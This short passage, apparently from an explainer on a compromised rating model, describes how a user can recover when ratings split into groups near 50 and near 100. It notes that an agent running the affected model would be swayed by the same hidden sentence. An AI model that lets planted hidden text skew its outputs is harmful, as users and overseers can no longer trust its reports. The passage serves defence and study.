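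A user can still recover by trying the service once and choosing whichever group of ratings, around 50 or around 100, is closer to their own score. If that score has the same spread as the honest ratings, the user will pick the wrong group less than one per cent of the time. But the user has to judge the result in person or with a different model, because an agent running the affected model would read the same hidden sentence.
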